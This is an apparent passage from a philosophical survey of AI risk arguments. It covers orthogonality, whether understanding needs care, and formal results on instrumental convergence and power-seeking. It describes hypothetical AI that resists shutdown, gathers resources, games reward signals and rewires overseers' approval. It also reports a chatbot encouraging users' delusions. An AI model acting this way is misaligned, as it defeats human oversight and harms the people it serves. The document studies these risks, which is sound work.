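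His account of how an agent would reflect on its goals is more convincing. Suppose a paperclip maximiser wonders whether it should protect ecosystems instead. It would compare the two goals by the standard it already has, which is how many paperclips each would produce. By that standard it will usually keep its present goal. It might switch if a more powerful machine offered it 10¹⁷ paperclips for doing so and threatened to destroy it otherwise, but its reason would still be to get more paperclips.

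The evolutionary biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why a very clever machine with the goal of making paperclips couldn't recognise that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper standard. Häggström answered that a machine that changed its goal for that reason would never have been a pure paperclip maximiser. He admits that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a stable goal of that kind.

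Müller and Cannon consider a machine that sees its goals are wrong but has no motive to change them. They say that anyone who relies on this possibility must defend it separately, and would no longer need the orthogonality thesis. This is a fair criticism of how people have stated the argument, but it doesn't remove the danger, because if such a machine is possible, the argument works without the thesis. Müller and Cannon also accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very great damage if people designed or used it badly.

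The strongest evidence for the view that knowing what is good gives an agent a motive to do it is that people revise their goals. But people usually have many goals, and often reconsider one because it conflicts with another. For example, a person who gives up a career for her children already cared about them. A machine with a similar mixture of goals might change in the same way, but one with a single goal would have no other goal to give it a reason to change.

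### People who know the rules

Psychopaths are the usual example of people who know what is right and don't care. If they really do know, then a person can know what is right without having a motive to do it.

There is some evidence that people can know what is right without being motivated to do it. In *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013) distinguished what people say they would do from what they judge to be right, and found that psychopathic traits affected only what people said they would do. *Rational, emotional, or both?* discusses the explanation that psychopathic people can tell right from wrong but are not motivated enough to act on it. It also mentions evidence that they find moral conflicts less unpleasant than other people do.

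Other findings suggest that people with psychopathic traits have incomplete moral knowledge. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that standard dilemmas test abstract principles, which people can apply without feeling anything. In its experiment, psychopathy did affect answers to separate questions about causing emotional distress. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a survey that asked some people whether they found an action acceptable and others whether society would. The results suggested that people with psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

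Aharoni and colleagues asked offenders to sort wrongs into moral wrongs and breaches of convention. *Psychopaths and blame* points out that the task was easier than it looked, because the researchers told participants that exactly half the items belonged in each group. Intelligence explained 54 per cent of the variation in their answers. Psychopathy as a whole didn't predict worse performance, but its emotional component did. A clever person can apparently learn much of how others use moral words without sharing their feelings, and a machine trained on human writing might too.

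Brain damage provides another test of whether moral judgement motivates people. The philosopher Adina Roskies described patients with injuries to the ventromedial cortex, a region at the front of the brain. They reason normally about moral questions but have trouble acting on their conclusions. They also lack the usual change in skin conductance when they see emotionally charged material, which Roskies took as a sign that they had no motivation. Her critics reply that the patients may be motivated, or may not be making real moral judgements.

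Hume's followers can easily explain these people as having the belief but lacking the desire. Internalists can reply that the psychopath uses "wrong" only to mean what other people call wrong, or that moral judgement guarantees a motive only in people who are rational or psychologically normal. These replies may save internalism as an account of moral judgement, but they make it useless as a safety guarantee. A machine could know exactly which acts people call wrong, and why, without making a moral judgement in the internalist's sense, and this would not make its predictions less accurate or its plans less dangerous.

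Someone who thinks that moral facts would move any rational agent can say that the psychopath doesn't fully grasp them. The results about distress give this reply some support, and some philosophers go further, holding that understanding itself involves caring. But if full moral knowledge requires feeling, learning more about everything else may not provide it. Psychopaths are also a problem for Müller and Cannon's view, because psychopaths have general intelligence and can reflect on their lives, yet aren't reliably good as a result.

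Psychopaths have human wants and a human upbringing, so they are a poor guide to what a machine would want. They show only that an agent can have considerable moral knowledge without the usual motive to act on it.

### The nanny and the genie

Designers may not need to settle any of this if a machine does what they mean. People who say "make everyone happy" don't mean that the machine should put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical linked with pleasure. A machine clever enough to do this to all of humanity would surely know that.

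Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, argues that the dopamine drip story is incoherent. An intelligent machine would know that its concepts are vague, that its probabilities may be wrong and that its designers may have made mistakes. If its programmers told it that the drip was not what they meant, it would have excellent evidence that its reasoning had gone wrong. The story requires the machine to treat its conclusion as beyond question, which contradicts what it knows about itself. Loosemore calls this assumption the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, and he expects a machine built on it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

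Rob Bensinger, a writer at MIRI, answered an earlier version of this argument in *The genie knows but doesn't care*. He agrees that a superintelligent genie would understand a wish better than the person who made it. But the genie acts on the goal its programmers wrote before it was clever enough to help them. If they got the goal wrong, the genie can later work out exactly what they meant and still have no reason to do it.

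The two sides use the word "mistake" differently. A commenter on *The genie knows but doesn't care* describes a program that uses Newton's laws to move a tennis racket. Its programmers want it to hit the ball, but a wrong instruction makes it always move the racket out of the way. It predicts the ball's path perfectly, and better physics would only help it miss. Loosemore's machine has good reason to correct a false belief, but its goal determines whether it has any reason to correct an unwanted goal.

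In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of his paper, Loosemore discusses Yudkowsky's suggestion that a machine required to check its plans with its programmers might rewire their brains so that they would approve. Loosemore asks why the machine wouldn't first check whether they approved of the rewiring. He thinks Yudkowsky implicitly assumes that the machine values efficiency above everything else, when designers could easily make efficiency a minor goal. This is a good objection to the claim that disaster is inevitable. But it relies on the designers having written a rule that covers the rewiring and that the machine prioritizes, so it doesn't show that intelligence alone would give a machine such a rule.

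### Where the goal is stored

Much of the dispute depends on whether a machine stores its goals separately from its knowledge. Suppose engineers train a small network to recognise smiling faces and tell a machine to maximise that network's output. The machine may learn a great deal about happiness, including that a drawing of a smile isn't happy, but this doesn't change the small network. If tiny drawings of smiles produce the highest output, the machine will make them.

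Now suppose the goal is defined by the machine's own concept of happiness, which it also uses to understand novels and predict what people will do. As the machine learns that people value freedom and friendship as well as pleasure, its goal changes too. It would reject the drip for the same reason it wouldn't say that a drugged prisoner has a happy life.

Loosemore thinks that real intelligence will be less like a logical machine that maximises an explicit utility function and closer to a system in which huge numbers of small elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy many weak constraints. Goals in such a system would depend on context, as thoughts do. He counted about seven billion working examples of human-level intelligence of this kind, namely people, and none that were logical machines. The comparison supports his view of how minds can work, but people also show that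 a mind of this kind can know what others want and ignore it.

Even a machine that shares our concepts may not act on the right one. It has separate concepts of what people want, what they say they want and what would make them press the "approve" button, and its designers have to connect its actions to the first. Bensinger accepts that a machine that cared about its programmers' intentions would be safe, but he thinks making it care is the hard part. Knowing an intention clearly isn't enough to make humans act on it. As Yudkowsky and Soares note in *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, people who learn that evolution shaped them to reproduce don't spend their lives donating to sperm and egg banks.

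### What language models change

Bensinger's argument relied partly on his expectation that programmers would have to specify a goal for a machine that was still too simple to understand that goal. But language models learn from human writing before developers train them to act as assistants. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* points out that these models must understand at a very early stage what people mean by helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, although they could understand this without being motivated by it.

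Developers no longer have to define honesty in code, because they can reward honest answers from a model that already has the concept. But the model also has a concept of what sounds honest, and training has to favour one over the other. Suppose the people rating its answers judge 99 cases in 100 correctly but prefer a convincing falsehood in the remaining case. A model that aims to be honest earns 99 rewards, and one that aims to sound honest earns 100. The better a model understands the raters, the more easily it can sound honest to them.

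Russell's example of a cancer machine that gives everyone tumours to speed up its trials shows that a system's behaviour depends heavily on which concept guides it. The machine reads the whole biomedical literature within hours, so it would know that patients must consent to trials. It goes ahead anyway because its goal is only to find a cure quickly.

Thorstad argues that we shouldn't assume future systems would receive their goals in such a crude form. People could state a goal in ordinary language, and a system that understood language would also understand the goal's unstated limits. In the test described earlier, GPT-4o rejected the tumour plan on the grounds that a cure is meant to save lives and end suffering. It had filled in the missing part of the instruction, as Loosemore would expect of a system that uses the same concepts for its goals and its knowledge.

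The titanium-cube machine could give the same answer because it would know what people wanted to hear, and it could understand a limit without being bound by it. Still, a chatbot's answer is some evidence about its behaviour, because answering is one of the ways it acts. Developers have trained chatbots to follow the intended meaning of requests, and the models usually do. Someone who had expected every system to follow instructions so literally that it caused disaster should change their mind to some extent.

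In *Wouldn't AI recognize our intrinsic moral worth?*, Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which an AI seems to have known what was good for people without acting on it. They observe that ChatGPT seems to know that people with psychosis should take their medication and sleep regularly, yet it has talked some of them out of taking their medication and encouraged their delusions. It may have been trying to please the person it was talking to, or continuing the conversation in the way its training had made most likely. Neither explanation requires a hostile goal, but under both, its medical knowledge did not control what it did.

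In a less serious example, Thorstad discusses a simple agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, in a place with plenty of keys, collected keys and ignored the chests. He doubts that a system trained on most areas of human knowledge would do this, and GPT-4o's response to him described hoarding keys as a poor strategy. Yet GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, sometimes fetched a useless key in the maze experiment described earlier. A model's ability to explain why a habit is pointless is therefore weak evidence that it doesn't have the habit. Researchers can get better evidence by giving a model tools and a task, and comparing its actions with its statements about what is wrong.

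## Whether understanding the world requires caring about it

Some philosophers would say that a language model that collects useless keys never understood the point of keys, because it has no stake in anything. They hold that nobody can understand anything without caring about something, which is a broader claim than the moral internalists make. If they are right, the first premise of the argument about harm may be false, because a system that cared about nothing might never learn to model the world accurately.

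### Grasping how things depend on one another

Someone can have many accurate beliefs about a subject without understanding it. Suppose two commuters have memorised the railway timetable, but only one knows that the branch-line train waits at the junction for the express. On a normal day they predict the same arrival times. When the express is twenty minutes late, only the commuter who knows about the connection can work out that the branch-line train will be late too.

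Philosophers who study knowledge have tried to define the kind of understanding the second commuter has. Jonathan Kvanvig holds that understanding means grasping how the pieces of a body of information fit together, including which pieces explain others. Stephen Grimm stresses the ability to tell how a change in one thing would change the others. Catherine Elgin adds that the pieces needn't all be true. The ideal gas law treats gas molecules as if they took up no room and didn't attract one another, yet a student who learns it can understand why a sealed can bursts in a fire.

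Kvanvig and Grimm disagree about whether someone can understand a subject through luck. Suppose a reader happens to pick the one accurate history of the Comanche people off a shelf of unreliable ones. Kvanvig thinks she can come to understand that history even if her luck means she doesn't know it, while Grimm thinks understanding is a kind of knowledge, which luck can rule out. This disagreement hardly matters for safety, because a machine that was right by luck would predict just as well as one that had knowledge.

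None of these accounts mentions caring. They say that understanding requires a model of how facts depend on one another, as well as the facts themselves. Richens and Everitt's theorem suggests that a sufficiently adaptable agent must have such a model. The agent could use it to work out that the branch-line train would be late, whether or not it cared about the delay.

### Searle's room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, the philosopher John Searle (1980) argued that a machine could give all the right answers and understand nothing. He imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read, and rules in English that tell him which shapes to pass out in response to the shapes that people pass in. Unknown to him, the people outside have sent in a story and questions about it, and his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He is doing what a computer does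 when it runs a program, and he doesn't understand a word of Chinese. Searle concluded that running a program is never enough for understanding.

One reply is that the whole system of man, rules and notes understands Chinese, even though the man doesn't. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rules and work outdoors. The system would then contain nothing that wasn't in him, and he still wouldn't know that the story was about a hamburger. In the 2006 interview *Intelligence and the ability to take responsibility* (Haugeland and Pagondiotis), the philosopher John Haugeland, himself a critic of AI, considers Searle's argument beside the point. Nobody had suggested that a computer's processor would understand Chinese, so the fact that a man doing the processor's job doesn't understand it proves little.

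Even if Searle is right, his argument doesn't show that a machine without understanding would be safe, because he stipulates that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's. If somebody asked the room in Chinese how to disable a robot's off switch, its instructions would work just as well whether or not anything in the room understood them.

### Relevance

Haugeland and Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI from the 1960s onwards, belong to a tradition that bears more directly on safety, because it makes claims about what machines can do. Its case that machines don't understand runs roughly as follows:

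1. Understanding a situation takes a sense of what is relevant in it.
2. Things are relevant only to someone to whom something matters.
3. Having thoughts about the world also takes a readiness to give them up when they turn out wrong.
4. Only someone who cares about getting things right has that readiness.
5. Computers don't care about anything.

Haugeland illustrated the problem of relevance with a sentence that Yehoshua Bar-Hillel proposed in 1960, "The box was in the pen." A translator has to decide whether "pen" means a playpen or a fountain pen. People know that a box won't usually fit inside a fountain pen. A program could store the sizes of these things, but it would also have to work out that size is relevant here, rather than colour or price. Trying every combination of facts soon becomes hopeless, since a thousand facts form 499,500 pairs and more than 166 million sets of three.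 Context can also change the answer. If the previous sentence was "They never found the microfilm", the box may be tiny and the pen a fountain pen.

Dreyfus thought that people avoid this search because they have bodies, needs and projects, which make some things stand out from the start. A thirsty person notices the tap without first considering everything else in the kitchen. In *The Role of the Body in Intelligent Behavior*, he suggested that detached, logical reasoning may grow out of, and be guided by, abilities that are more engaged with the world, such as the pattern recognition that people share with animals.

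But a goal might serve the same purpose as a need. In *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, another part of their online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an agent has to investigate the unfamiliar to do well, but say it can do so by calculating what the information is likely to be worth. Suppose a machine sees a discoloured patch of ground and estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that digging there will turn up something worth 500 to it. The expected return of 0.5 is more than the 0.2 it loses by digging, so it digs, without feeling curious. They also point to Stockfish, a chess program that beats the best human players without feeling happy when it wins or sad when it loses.

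The calculation shows that a machine needs no feelings to decide whether a given patch is worth digging up, but not how the machine came to consider that patch rather than everything else in view. Dreyfus could say that choosing what to consider is the hard part, and that it happens before the calculation begins.

### Caring about being right

Haugeland's best-known remark on the subject comes from a 1979 essay about language: "The trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't give a damn" (quoted by Rousse (2025) in *Language, Technology, & Care*). Lancaster University's course notes *The Prospects for AI* retell one of the essay's examples. A friend of Haugeland's had a pet rat, which was frightened by a dog and ran up her trouser leg. She very sheepishly let down her jeans in public to get it out. German has several words for "sheepish", some suggesting that a person is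 simple or stupid and others that she is bashful. Haugeland argued that a translator could choose the right one only by appreciating the friend's embarrassment, which requires a sense of oneself as someone who can be embarrassed.

Haugeland later extended the point from jokes to science. Scientists run experiments that could contradict their theories. He thought that someone who didn't mind a contradiction between theory and measurement couldn't be a scientist, because they would have no reason to find out which was wrong. Sometimes a scientist also has to be willing to give up the whole theory. He believed that thoughts can be about the world in their own right only if somebody takes this sort of responsibility for them. Otherwise they get their meaning from people, as the words in a book do.

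The philosopher and computer scientist Brian Cantwell Smith made a similar distinction between reckoning and judgement. Drossbucket's *Let's try and understand Brian Cantwell Smith again* (2022) explains that a system is reckoning when it handles representations but can't itself hold them accountable to the things they represent. A system with judgement knows the difference between a thing and a description of it, and defers to the thing when the two conflict.

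Smith gives the example of a computer told to copy a file to the USB stick in a certain slot. A trickster swaps the stick just before the copying starts, and the computer copies the file to the wrong one. A person might be fooled too, but Smith argues that the computer cannot distinguish "whatever is in the slot" from the particular stick its user meant. A programmer could make it check the serial number, but a trickster could forge that, and the computer would still only be tracking "whatever has this serial number". People also recognise things by their features, so it is hard to say what a person has beyond more checks and a desire to use them, though Smith would answer that the desire is what matters.

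Drossbucket finds it unclear whether Smith is describing a specific mechanism or leaving room for a future theory. Smith also uses "judgement" in its everyday moral sense, which includes wisdom and a concern for justice. So a machine could lack judgement in his sense because it was unjust, even if it always picked out the right USB stick.

Several writers think that caring is an essential part of understanding. *Giving a Damn*, a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of essays on Haugeland, discusses the view that things in the world make sense only to someone with a personal stake in them. Lemelin (2025), in *Haugeland’s understanding*, applies this view to large language models and criticises theories on which understanding is built up by adding one capacity to another. If Lemelin is right, engineers couldn't first build a machine that understood the world and then decide whether to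 make it care.

### Too limited to be dangerous, or competent and indifferent

If understanding the world requires caring about it, and machines don't care about anything, they may model the world too poorly to do much damage. But they may still model it well enough to change it, and they would then be dangerous because they wouldn't care what they damaged.

In a 2018 interview with the British Academy Review, the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden gave two reasons why robots won't take over: they won't be intelligent enough, and they won't want to. Her argument for the second, in *The Margaret Boden Lecture 2018* (Boden, 2018), is that people adopt goals because of their needs, whereas computers have no needs and so have no real goals and can't care about anything. But she conceded in the interview that machines trying to solve the problems we give them "might come up with solutions which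 don't suit us". The coffee robot's plan to disable its switch is one such solution. Conscious Entities' *Meh bots* (2018) agrees with her that no current computer has human motives, but doubts that this rules out a takeover.

In *Reckoning and Judgment*, Smith expected AI to produce "world-changing reckoning systems" but nothing close to judgement. His distinction between the two is therefore no reassurance about AI's power, since a system could transform the world without understanding it in his sense.

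The philosopher B. Scot Rousse, who studied under Dreyfus, reaches a similar position in Without Why's *AI's Indifferent Intelligence*, a post from July 2026. He describes today's AI as able to do astonishing things and answer questions about how to do something, but indifferent to what it is doing and whether it is worth doing. He thinks the paperclip maximiser goes wrong because it can't ask whether paperclips are worth making. By care he means involvement in a world where some things matter and others don't, rather than just affection.

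A language model can write an answer to "Why?", as GPT-4o did when it refused the tumour plan. Rousse's description fits such a model only if the answer doesn't guide its actions.

In *Who cares about a computation?*, the mathematician David Spivak (2026) proposes a distinction between caring and having a goal. To care about something, in his account, is to see a possibility for it and stay faithful to that possibility beyond any particular model, measurement or goal. He imagines a computer put in charge of a patient and told that success means detecting a heartbeat. The computer might install a device that makes heartbeat sounds while the patient dies. Someone who cared about the patient would see that the sound no longer reflected the patient's condition, and would rush to help.

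The computer in this story can pursue its target stubbornly without caring about anything. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* uses "wanting" for this weaker property, the tendency to keep steering towards an outcome when obstacles appear. The argument about harm requires only this kind of wanting.

### What machines without agreed signs of care can do

Haugeland's examples can be used to test the reassuring view. Language models in 2026 routinely work out which sort of pen a box is in, and choose a German word for "sheepish" that suggests embarrassment. His sentences have been in print for decades, so a model could have learned the answers, but models also handle new sentences of the same kind. By the end of 2026, AI systems were finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove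 for decades.

These results count heavily against the claim that a machine has to care before it can pick out what is relevant. A defender could say the systems have started to care, but there is no agreed sign that they have. Haugeland called early AI's results on relevance "never better than dismal", but he was describing programs that manipulated stored symbols by explicit rules. He knew of no argument that the problem was unsolvable in principle.

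Haugeland's idea of borrowed meaning suggests a better defence. The people who wrote a language model's training texts had needs, got embarrassed and noticed what mattered to them. A model can learn the patterns this left in their writing without sharing their concerns, much as a student can learn from a cookbook which flavours go together without having tasted them. Machines may therefore still lack understanding in Haugeland's sense. But a plan based on borrowed understanding can still work, so accepting this defence means giving up the claim that machines that don't care about anything are too limited to be dangerous.

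The successes in mathematics and software are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. A proof checker rejects invalid steps whether or not the prover cares about avoiding them, and software tests catch some errors in the same way. Without a reliable check, somebody may have to care about the result. Spivak reports that, as of 2026, language models do a poor job for him unless he keeps watching their answers. This is one user's experience, and a lack of skill could also explain it. Still, it fits the lapses of effort that Everitt and colleagues found in the block-stacking task.

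If Spivak is right, indifferent systems may fail at long, unsupervised projects, including harmful ones. This protection is limited, because it would disappear wherever the steps of a harmful project were easy to check, and because a system that works carelessly can also cause damage by accident.

### Machines that care about something else

If the trouble is indifference, building machines that care might not solve it. Rousse reports an exchange with his friend Blake Elias, who pointed out that a machine able to care might not care about the same things as people. Once it stopped merely appearing to care about the tasks people set it, they might find that it cared about neither the tasks nor the people.

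The tradition's account of care gives this worry some support. Rousse says that what people care about depends on their personal histories and can lead them to act against reason and morality. Spivak also denies that care is the same as goodness, using Hitler as an example. Spivak argues that Hitler's project was bound to fail on its own terms, because Jews were not what held Germany back. But the project killed millions of people before it failed, so misguided care can do great harm even if it eventually defeats itself.

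Spivak expects people to invent caring computers, which he calls "careputers". He imagines an AI that looks after the servers it runs on. To care about them, the AI would have to be bothered by damage to them, and repairing them would have to be the easiest way to stop being bothered. Just tracking their condition wouldn't be enough. He doesn't know how to specify this. If someone did it, the AI would be concerned for its own survival independently of any task, unlike Russell's coffee robot.

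Others are more hopeful. The Cognitive Revolution's *Controlling Tools or Aligning Creatures?* describes how Emmett Shear and his company, Softmax, want to give AI systems a capacity for genuine care. They are developing multi-agent simulations designed to encourage cooperation and social cohesion. Elias's worry applies here too, because agents that learned to care about one another in a simulation might not care about people outside it.

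In Without Why's *Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026), Rousse treats care as a set of skills, such as noticing what matters, putting it into words and committing to it. His main concern is that people will lose these skills if AI systems solve every problem for them and choose their options in advance. This could happen even if no AI system ever pursued a goal against anyone's wishes.

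### What each view predicts

The views differ in what they lead us to expect from future systems.

| View | What it predicts that the others do not |
|---|---|
| Understanding is grasping how things depend on one another | A system understands more whenever its causal model improves, whether or not it cares |
| Running a program is never understanding (Searle) | No test of a program's behaviour can show that it understands |
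| Competence requires care (Dreyfus) | Systems without care will stop improving at tasks that depend on relevance |
| Machines are competent but indifferent (Smith, Rousse) | Systems will become very powerful and still never question the goals that people give them |
| Calculation can replace care (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Systems will investigate surprises as well as people do, even in pursuit of strange goals that nobody gave them |
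| Machines could come to care (Elias) | Some systems will drop their assigned tasks for concerns of their own |

A simulated hospital ward could distinguish between some of these predictions. Suppose researchers tell a system to keep a patient alive, score it by a heartbeat monitor and leave a recording of a heartbeat within its reach. A system that aims only at the score will play the recording if that is easier than treating the patient. A system that aims at the patient's survival will treat the patient, and so will one that cares about the patient.

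To distinguish a system that cares from one whose fixed goal is the patient's survival, the researchers could add that the patient has refused further treatment. The system with the fixed goal would continue treatment, while one that cared in Spivak's sense would reconsider what it was trying to achieve. But a system with a broader fixed goal, such as respecting the patient's wishes, would also stop treatment, so the researchers would have to keep inventing cases that its goal didn't cover.

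## Why power is useful for many different goals

In the simulated hospital ward, a system that aims at a high score would act differently from one that aims at the patient's survival, but both need electricity, and neither can achieve its goal once it is switched off. The argument's fourth premise, that more power helps with most goals, generalises from cases like this. Thorstad separates the claim that power is useful from the claim that agents would pursue it, which is harder to establish.

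### Omohundro's and Bostrom's lists

In his 2008 paper, Omohundro described "drives", tendencies that a system will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), he grouped them into self-protection, acquiring resources, using resources efficiently and self-improvement. Bostrom lists five convergent goals: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, better thinking, better technology and resources. He finds the word "drive" misleading because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to stay out of trouble, for example, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it.

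Survival is on both lists because an agent with a goal that extends into the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent still exists. But Bostrom points out that software that can copy itself may accept losing one copy if another with the same goal carries on. Omohundro thinks each copy would still usually protect itself, because it would be more certain of its own commitment to the goal than of the other copies' commitment.

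An agent also has a reason to keep its final goals. Omohundro's chess robot would resist a programmer who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. But sometimes an agent can serve its current goals by changing them. A system that was running out of money might let a company pay it to care about promoting the company's products, and an agent might make itself value keeping its promises so that others would trust it. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all. Once an agent drops a goal, it no longer has any reason to take the means to it, so at no point does it act irrationally. But an agent that still has a goal can usually serve it by keeping it, so goal preservation is still useful for many different goals.

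Better thinking helps an agent choose better plans. Omohundro notes that a system spends resources on improving an algorithm once and benefits for as long as it runs, so it should make such improvements early. Bostrom adds that thinking also uses resources and isn't always worth it. The larva of the sea squirt, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its own brain. Similarly, an agent with reliable expert advice may need little knowledge of its own.

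Better technology lets an agent get more from the same materials and energy, but which technologies are better depends on the agent's goals and situation. Bostrom gives the example of handloom weavers who opposed mechanised looms. The looms produced cloth more efficiently, but the weavers had good reason to expect the looms to make their skills worthless.

Resources such as matter, energy and computing power are useful for almost any project. Even the chess robot could spend money on chess books and tutors. People often gather wealth for status, but Bostrom argues that a machine with no rivals could still have reason to gather more than it needed to run. A machine that cared only about its home planet could use material from other planets to build defences, or computers for working out better plans. If it could build probes that copied themselves, it would need to launch only one to start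 collecting that material. He accepts that an agent without such technology might find that expansion took too many resources, and that one that arrived after its competitors might find nothing left to take.

A goal belongs on these lists only if pursuing it is better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. Arbital's article *Instrumental convergence* gives the example of a traveller who wants to get to San Francisco. A $20,000 plane ticket would get her there, but so would a $400 one. Trading with people can also be worse than the alternatives, as it might be for Bostrom's machine that calculates digits of pi.

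### Options that the model has to show

An agent can plan to use an option only if its world model includes it. According to Arbital's article, a system won't see more computing power as useful unless it understands that it is a program and that more computing power helps it achieve more of its goals. The chess program described earlier would play better on a faster computer, but its model covers only the board, so it can't plan to get one. Omohundro's self-improving systems need even more knowledge, including a precise model of their own design.

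A system could also learn to seek power without understanding why power is useful. If programmers give a system more computing power and it then does better, training may reinforce whatever the system did to get the upgrade. The system could then pick up a habit of seeking computing power. This habit would be less flexible than a plan, because the system wouldn't recognise other ways of getting the same benefit.

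### Counting end states

A small example shows why staying on is useful for many goals. Suppose a machine will finish in one of five states. One is shutdown, and the machine can reach any of the other four by staying on. If five different rewards are assigned to the states at random, each state is equally likely to get the highest reward. Shutdown is therefore best in one case out of five and staying on is best in the other four, even though none of the rewards is for survival itself.

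This count depends on how many end states the machine's model includes. If the model includes shutdown and only one of the four other end states, staying on will look best half the time. If it includes all four, staying on will look best 80 per cent of the time, and with 99 alternatives to shutdown, 99 per cent of the time. The more a machine learns about what it could do while running, the less likely shutdown is to be the best option it knows of.

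These percentages depend on treating every assignment of rewards as equally likely, although developers don't choose rewards at random. They also depend on how finely one divides the end states.

### The theorems of Turner and colleagues

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned this kind of counting into theorems. They used a Markov decision process, as Russell did for the coffee robot. The world has a finite number of states, and the agent gets a reward R(*s*) whenever it is in state *s*. A reward that comes one step later counts for only γ times as much, where γ is between 0 and 1. V\*(*s*, γ) is the total that the best policy can expect to earn starting from *s*. The power of a state is then

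Power(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(*s*, γ) − R(*s*)]

Here E is an average over many possible reward functions, so a state has high power if an agent starting there can expect to do well whatever its goal turns out to be. The formula subtracts R(*s*) because the agent can't change where it already is. The fraction in front keeps the result from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

For example, suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down stays in that state forever, so its power is the average reward, 1/2. If an agent can settle in whichever of two states it prefers, its power is 2/3, because the larger of two random numbers averages 2/3. With four states to choose from, its power is 4/5.

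These figures change with the range of reward functions. If only shutdown earned a reward, shutdown would be the most powerful state. Turner and colleagues therefore compare two states across many versions of a range. They start from any range of reward functions and produce every version of it that results from swapping rewards among the states. Then they count how many versions give each state more power than the other. They write "≥most" when one state's count is at least as high as the other's, whatever range they started from.

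They also needed a way to compare options. Each policy produces a pattern of visits, which records how often the agent will be in each state, with later visits counting for less. F(*s*) is the set of all the patterns available from *s*. It contains a copy of F(*s*′) if swapping the labels of some pairs of states turns every pattern in F(*s*′) into a pattern in F(*s*). The first theorem is that states with more options tend to have more power:

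If F(*s*) contains a copy of F(*s*′), then Power(*s*, γ) ≥most Power(*s*′, γ).

The second theorem is about actions. P(*s*, *a*, γ) is the probability that *a* is a best move in state *s*. Suppose that actions *a* and *a*′ lead to parts of the world that the agent can't reach by any other move, and that the options after *a* contain a copy of the options after *a*′. Then

P(*s*, *a*, γ) ≥most P(*s*, *a*′, γ).

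In their example, an agent can enter a room on the left, enter a room on the right or shut down. Each room has two states that the agent can move between. The agent can stay indefinitely in either state of the right-hand room, but in only one state of the left-hand room. The second theorem implies that going right does at least as well in the vote as going left, which does at least as well as shutting down.

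In the proof, if a reward function makes going left strictly better than going right, swapping the rewards of the matching states in the two rooms makes going right strictly better. Each reward function that favors left is therefore paired with a different one that favors right, so those favoring left can't outnumber those favoring right.

This argument guarantees only that at least half of the rearranged versions of a reward function don't favour the smaller set of options over the larger one. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) proves a stronger guarantee for agents that maximise their average reward over the long run. In the example with the two rooms, at least three quarters of the rearranged versions of any reward function make it best to avoid shutdown. This matches the simple count, since shutdown is one of the four states where the agent can stay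 for good. In the video game Pac-Man, according to the paper, perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best to die immediately.

The theorems assume an agent that can see which state it is in and always follows an optimal policy. Such an agent behaves as if it had a perfect world model, so it uses options that a real system might never discover. Turner and colleagues expect their main conclusions to hold for less capable agents but haven't proved it. They also only conjecture that such agents would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. And they acknowledge that some rearrangements of the rewards may be more likely in practice, because designers try to specify good rewards.

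Even in this framework, moving to a more powerful state isn't always the best choice for most goals. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which it is suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because power averages a state's usefulness across goals, so a state can have a lot of power by being extremely useful for only a few of them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, modelled an agent taking resources in a universe divided into regions, where resources from one region let the agent do more in others. Suppose the agent doesn't care what happens in the region where people live, can take resources from it at a net gain, and can use them to get a better result elsewhere than it otherwise could. They proved that every best plan then involves taking resources from the people's region. Caring a little about the region may not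 protect it. If the state of that region can change the agent's utility by at most 3, and the extra resources would add 5 elsewhere, the agent will still take them. It will trade with people instead if trading yields more, which is less likely if it is much stronger than they are. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient, so the model shows which plans are best for the agent, but not whether a limited machine would find them.

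### Agents with random utility functions

These results rely on fairly specific assumptions, such as rewards that arrive step by step or a world made of separate regions. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) makes fewer assumptions. It represents an agent's future as a decision tree that branches wherever the agent makes a choice or a chance event occurs. Every path ends in one of a finite number of outcomes. A strategy specifies what the agent will do at each choice, so it determines the probability of each outcome. This set of probabilities is called a lottery, and the more lotteries an agent can pick from, the more power it has.

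Tarsney assumes that the agent maximises expected utility but that we know nothing about what it values. He therefore imagines drawing its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of any outcomes must give an equally likely utility function, no region of possible utility functions can have zero probability, and the agent can't value every outcome equally. He then considers an agent choosing between two positions, and proves a result about its choice for each of four ways one position could give it more power.

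| What the more powerful position offers | What a random agent does |
|---|---|
| All the other position's lotteries, and some extra ones | It is more likely than not to choose this position |
| Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction | It chooses this position with probability 1 |
| All the other's lotteries and some extra ones, after relabelling the outcomes | It is at least as likely to choose this position as the other |
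| Lotteries that extend beyond the other's in every direction, after relabelling the outcomes | It is more likely than not to choose this position |

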